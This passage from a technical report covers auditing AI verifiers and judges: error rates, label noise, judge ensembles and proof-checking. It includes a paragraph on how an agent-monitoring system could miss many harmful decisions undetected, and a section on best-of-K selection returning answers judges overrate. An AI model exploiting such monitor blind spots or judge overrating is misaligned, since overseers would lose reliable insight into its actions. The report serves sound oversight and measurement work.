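With t = 0.90 and f = 0.10, a reading of 26% corresponds to a true share of 20%. With t = 0.80 and f = 0.02, the same reading corresponds to a true share of 31%.

The February figure narrows the range. If t is greater than f, the reading can't be lower than f, so f must have been under 1% in February. If f was still under 1% in August, at least 25% of the work was at AL4. A constant tendency to overrate Claude can't explain the rise, because it would have inflated the February figure too.

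An error that grew between the two months could explain it. Suppose the raters are right whenever a person wrote the record, but overrate 30% of the lower-level work that Claude wrote up. If Claude wrote up 3% of such work in February and 60% in August, f rises from 0.9% to 18%. A reading of 26% then corresponds to a true share of about 10%, if the raters recognise all the AL4 work. In this example, the raters are the same in both months and only the records change. To rule this out, people could rate a random sample of tasks from both months without seeing the dates or the models' ratings.

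METR, an outside research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined a related question, how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, and had access to non-public data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can't determine from the redacted reports whether they had. Acceleration also differs from the share of work that Claude leads, so a good estimate of one wouldn't validate an estimate of the other.

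Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who would monitor metrics such as this index. These evaluators could measure t and f.

### Correcting an acceptance rate

Once t and f are known, anyone can work backwards from a verifier's acceptance rate to the generator's accuracy. If the verifier accepts a share A of all outputs, solving the equation above for p gives

p = (A − f) / (t − f)

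Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. The table shows the correction for a verifier that accepts 80% of a generator's outputs and 95% of the correct ones.

| False acceptance rate f | Share of outputs that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0% | 84.2% |
| 20% | 80.0% |
| 40% | 72.7% |
| 60% | 57.1% |
| 80% | 0.0% |

An 80% acceptance rate is compatible with any accuracy from 0% to 84%, depending on f. If an auditor measured f at 40% on another model's errors, but it is 60% on this generator's, the corrected accuracy estimate will be 15.6 points too high. Sometimes such a mismatch produces an impossible result. For example, if a verifier accepts 30% of outputs and f is assumed to be 40%, the estimated accuracy is negative, so the assumed f can't be right for this generator.

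The error rates are estimates, so their uncertainty carries over to the corrected accuracy. Suppose an auditor measured t on 100 correct outputs and f on 100 wrong ones, then ran the verifier on 1,000 new outputs. The corrected accuracy of 72.7% would have a 95% interval of roughly 64% to 81%. Labelling 200 random outputs without the verifier would have given a narrower interval, about 67% to 79%. The correction reduces the labelling needed only when the auditor can reuse the error rates on later batches from the same generator.

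### Collecting and labelling the errors

An audit starts with outputs the generator produces in actual use, not with invented mistakes. Han cites work by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when these came from outside.

The sample has to include both accepted and rejected outputs. Reviewing only accepted outputs gives the precision of acceptance but not f, which also depends on how many wrong outputs the verifier rejected. An auditor can label equal numbers from both groups as long as the results are scaled to the groups' real sizes. Suppose the verifier accepted 8,000 of 10,000 outputs, and the auditor labels 200 accepted and 200 rejected ones, finding 27 and 164 wrong, respectively. Each labelled accepted output represents 40 outputs, and each labelled rejected output represents 10. The auditor therefore estimates that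 the verifier accepted 1,080 wrong outputs and rejected 1,640, so f is about 40%. Without the scaling, f would seem to be 27 out of 191, or 14%.

The next step is to label the sample using a method that fails for different reasons than the verifier does, such as an exact calculation or an expert's check against the original source. Labelers shouldn't see the verifier's verdict before they label an output.

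In a study of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Anthropic had a model read transcripts of users' sessions and classify each session by its main purpose, then compared the labels with telemetry, which the software records automatically. More than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code showed code changes. A misleading transcript could cause the model to mislabel a session but wouldn't alter the telemetry. The check covers only part of the task, though, because code can also change in a session with a different main purpose. The 90% would also be unimpressive if nearly all sessions changed some code. The percentage of sessions with other labels that showed code changes would show how well the model separates the two groups.

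The auditor uses the labels to estimate t and f, and reports an interval for each. If the verifier accepted 40 of 100 wrong outputs drawn at random, the 95% interval for f runs from about 31% to 50%.

The audit should also test the verifier on the kind of decision it will make. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites an audit by Landesberg of a judge that picked the best of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's overall correlation with the labels greatly overstated how well it chose, because much of that correlation came from differences between prompts. A judge can achieve a high overall correlation by predicting which prompts tend to get good answers, even if it is poor at choosing between answers to the same prompt.

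### Repeating the verdicts

An auditor who plans to run several checks also needs to know how often they repeat one another's mistakes. Two verdicts on each wrong output are enough to estimate the correlation in Han's model of serial checks. Suppose 200 wrong outputs each get two verdicts. Both verdicts accept 30 outputs, exactly one accepts 60, and neither accepts the other 110. The average acceptance rate is 120 out of 400, or 30%, so independent verdicts would both accept 9% of the outputs, or 18. The correlation is

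(0.15 − 0.09) / (0.30 × 0.70) = 0.29

To test the model, Han fits it to a few checks and then predicts the results of further ones. Given these numbers, if the chance of acceptance follows a beta distribution, about 18 of the 200 wrong outputs should pass three checks, compared with 5 if the checks were independent. If the auditor runs the third check and finds that well over 18 pass, that would mean more errors nearly always pass than the beta distribution allows.

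An auditor can measure the correlation between a verifier's repeated calls by collecting two verdicts from it on each output. To learn what a different verifier would add, the auditor needs that verifier's verdicts on the same outputs.

The audit has to start again when the generator changes, since a test suite that catches almost all of a weak model's errors may miss many of a strong one's. A change in how the system uses the generator can also require a new audit. If the system generates K answers and returns the one with the highest score, it tends to return answers that the judges overrate. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves an upper limit on how much the judges overrate the returned answer on average, and this limit grows with the square root of log K. If the errors in the judges' average score are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5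 points, the limit is about 12 points for 16 answers and 17 points for 256. In that case, an audit of random answers would show an average overstatement of zero.

### Errors that almost always pass

Blind spots limit the reliability of even the longest series of checks, and they are also the hardest errors to measure. If an audit of 300 wrong outputs finds no blind spots, the 95% upper limit on their share of wrong outputs is still about 1%.

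It is hard to tell whether errors that pass every check in the audit would always pass. If 5% of wrong outputs pass all ten checks, for example, at least two explanations fit that result.

| Explanation | Pass 10 checks | Pass 100 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of errors always pass | 5% | 5% |
| 8.4% of errors pass each check 95% of the time | 5% | 0.05% |

The second explanation also predicts that some errors will be accepted exactly nine times, but other errors that usually pass would produce the same count. Han estimates that R verdicts per output can resolve acceptance rates near 100% only to within about 1/R. Ten verdicts therefore can't reliably distinguish a 95% acceptance rate from a 100% rate, although the two lead to very different results over a long series of checks.

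Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Mint reports that an online monitor analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. The rate could be low because the agents rarely did anything harmful or because the monitor rarely detected it. If one in 10,000 of the decisions that passed were harmful, the monitor would have missed about 100,000 harmful decisions, yet a reviewer who checked a random 1,000 of those that passed would have a 90% chance of finding none. Planting known violations would show how well the monitor catches violations of that kind, but not how well it catches the more worrying kinds that nobody has thought to plant.

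### How far a judge can replace labels

Since labels are expensive, developers would like to replace most of them with a model's verdicts. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines many of these verdicts with a few true labels.

Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of 10,000 outputs, and a person labels a random 400 of them. The verifier accepts 83% of these 400, but only 75% of the 400 are correct. Its acceptance rate on the sample is 8 points too high, so the method estimates the accuracy over all 10,000 outputs at 80 − 8 = 72%. The labels alone would give an estimate of 75%, but the verifier accepts a smaller share of the full set than of the sample, which suggests that the sample is a little easier than average.

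A biased verifier doesn't bias this estimate, because the labels come from the same outputs and correct for the bias. Frequent verifier errors only make the estimate less precise. Let ρ be the correlation between the verdicts and true correctness. If verdicts are free and weighted optimally, the number of labels needed for a given precision falls by a fraction ρ². For the verifier with t = 0.95 and f = 0.40, and a generator that is right 72.7% of the time, ρ² is 0.375, so the auditor needs 250 labels instead of 400. If f is 0.60 and the generator is right 57.1% of the time, the reduction is only 19%.

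*LLM as Judge Won't Beat Twice the Data*, by Dorner and colleagues, shows that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, the method can at best halve the number of labels needed.

We can see why by looking at verdicts that are simply right or wrong. Suppose a generator is wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions and a judge's verdicts are also wrong on 100. The judge is most useful if it catches all 100 wrong answers, so that its own mistakes are all false rejections. It then rejects 200 answers, only half of which are wrong, and ρ² is 0.44. If both error rates equal m, which is below one half, the best possible value is

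ρ² = (1 − 2m) / (2(1 − m))

This value is always less than 1/2. It is 0.29 when both are right 70% of the time, and 0.49 when both are right 98% of the time. More mistakes by the judge would lower it, as long as the judge still rejects wrong answers more often than correct ones.

A better judge can replace many more labels. If its verdicts were wrong on only 20 of the 1,000 questions, ρ² would be about 0.8. Judges can therefore replace most labels for weak models, but not for a new model at least as good as any available judge, which is often the model developers most want to evaluate. A judge's verdicts can be more accurate than its own answers if checking is easier than solving. But on a yes-or-no question, a judge that checks by comparing against its own answer gives a correct verdict only when that answer is correct.

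### When only experts can label

For research mathematics, each label may cost an expert hours of work, and most of the proofs that a model proposes may be invalid. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, use a verifier to reduce the number of invalid proofs that experts have to read, while requiring it to keep nearly all valid ones. In this report's notation, the number of proofs that experts review for each valid one they receive is

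1 + (1 − p)·f / (p·t)

The number of accepted proofs that experts read per valid one is, on average, 1 divided by the precision of acceptance, which is the share of accepted proofs that are valid. If 1% of proofs are valid and the verifier accepts 95% of those, experts read about 43 proofs per valid one when the verifier also accepts 40% of invalid proofs, and about 22 when it accepts 20% of them. Without a verifier, they would read 100.

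Nie and colleagues lower f by splitting the check in two. One component divides a proof into smaller and smaller parts and lists possible errors in each. A second component judges whether each possible error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The system rejects a proof if any possible error scores high enough. Judging a specific error was easier than judging a whole proof. On a set of research-level problems, the same model ranked invalid cases above valid ones with probability 0.90 when it judged errors and 0.68 when it judged whole proofs.

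The table gives the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected on three benchmarks while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. All methods used the open model gpt-oss-120b.

| | Putnam100 | H2V | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated verdicts on the whole solution | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| Separate proposal and checking of errors | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| The same, with a trained error checker | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

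Nie and colleagues report that, on average across their experiments, experts would have to read 46% fewer invalid solutions than with voting, and 57% fewer with the trained checker.

These figures assume a well-chosen threshold. Nie and colleagues chose theirs using the true labels and did not address calibration, though they suggest using a small labelled sample or a similar set of problems. A small sample gives weak assurance. To be 95% confident that a verifier rejects fewer than 5% of valid proofs, an auditor needs to see the verifier accept 59 valid proofs without rejecting any, and a new research area may not have that many.

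Reading a sample of the rejected proofs is unlikely to show that a verifier is rejecting valid ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 proofs are valid, and the verifier rejects 5 of them along with 7,920 invalid ones. An expert who read 200 random rejected proofs would have about a 12% chance of finding a valid one. A verifier could therefore discard important discoveries for a long time without anyone noticing.

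### Errors in the labels

Even a small rate of human labelling errors can distort an audit of a verifier. Suppose a generator is right on 900 of 1,000 questions, and a verifier accepts 95% of its correct answers and 5% of its wrong ones. A person who mislabels a random 3% of answers marks 27 correct answers as wrong and 3 wrong ones as correct. The verifier accepts about 31 of the 124 answers labelled wrong, so its false acceptance rate appears to be 25% instead of 5%. This distortion grows as the generator improves, because mislabelled correct answers make up more of the apparent errors.

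Mistakes shared by the verifier and the person labeling the answers make the verifier look more reliable than it is. Suppose a verifier accepts 40 of 100 wrong answers, and the labeler marks 20 of those 40 as correct. The measured false acceptance rate is then 20 out of 80, or 25%, when the true rate is 40%. A second labeler can catch random slips, but may miss the same 20 answers if both labelers have the same training or find the same argument convincing.

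*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* analyses this problem for panels of judges that give numerical scores. If every judge makes the same error, the auditor can't detect it from the scores alone and needs an outside reference, as with a wrong answer that a model repeats consistently.

The auditor calculates each judge's error by subtracting the reference score from the judge's score, so a mistake in the reference appears in every judge's measured error and looks like an error the judges share. Suppose the judges' true errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2, and the reference has independent errors with a variance of 0.5. The measured correlation is (0.2 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.47. A panel of nine judges worth 3.5 independent votes would then seem to be worth only 1.9.

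Using two references can remove this effect. The auditor measures the judges' errors once against each reference and calculates the covariance between the two sets of measurements. If the references' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, the references' errors cancel out on average. According to the paper, independence is most credible when the references work differently, such as an exact checker and a separate judge. Two related language models may share errors that don't cancel. If two references give very different results for the same panel, at least one of them is contributing errors, but the auditor can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

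This correction doesn't directly apply to right-or-wrong labels. A mislabelled answer always gets the opposite of its true label, so labelling mistakes depend on whether the answer is correct, as the judges' mistakes do.

### Ranking anchors by their source

When nobody has measured a verifier's error rates, a user can at least ask where its anchor comes from. Yin proposes a ranking called Verification Autonomy Levels, based on who supplies the condition being checked and what a pass guarantees.

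| Level | Source of the anchor | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A language model's own claim | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules derived from the problem's text or code | The output matches the rules |
| L2 | An objective source independent of the generator | The output is correct |
| L3 | A property encoded in a system that can decide it | Nothing is missing, for that property |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | Nothing is missing, within that domain |
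| L5 | A system that covers any property | Completeness everywhere, which Yin argues is impossible |

The ranking separates correctness from completeness. Substituting a proposed solution into an equation can show that it is correct, but not that the equation has no other solutions. In Yin's view, better testing can't turn an L2 check into an L3 one, because no amount of sampling proves that nothing is missing, although a solver that finds every solution can prove it. He argues that completeness is possible only for properties that can be stated formally, so fact-checking and medical diagnosis can reach L2 at most for open-ended questions.

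By these rules, Anthropic's index is at L0, because language models judge work done by models from the same company. Comparing the ratings with telemetry could raise part of the index to L2. Even with perfect ratings, the index might be incomplete, because it can't count work that left no trace in the records.

The levels are useful as a set of questions, but they don't replace error rates. A reference answer counts as L2 even if it comes from a benchmark whose key is often wrong, in which case a pass at L2 guarantees much less than the table suggests. L0 includes both verifiers that accept everything and verifiers that catch most errors. Yin describes an L0 self-checking scheme whose verdicts were right 66.7% of the time.

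There is little evidence for the ranking. Yin, the only author, classified 17 papers, 11 of them from their abstracts alone, and corrected one classification after a closer reading. He describes his four case studies as exercises in using the framework, and in two of them, mathematics and code generation, verification didn't improve accuracy. Nobody has shown that verifiers at higher levels have lower error rates in practice. Testing that would require auditing many verifiers at each level on the errors of the generators they actually check.
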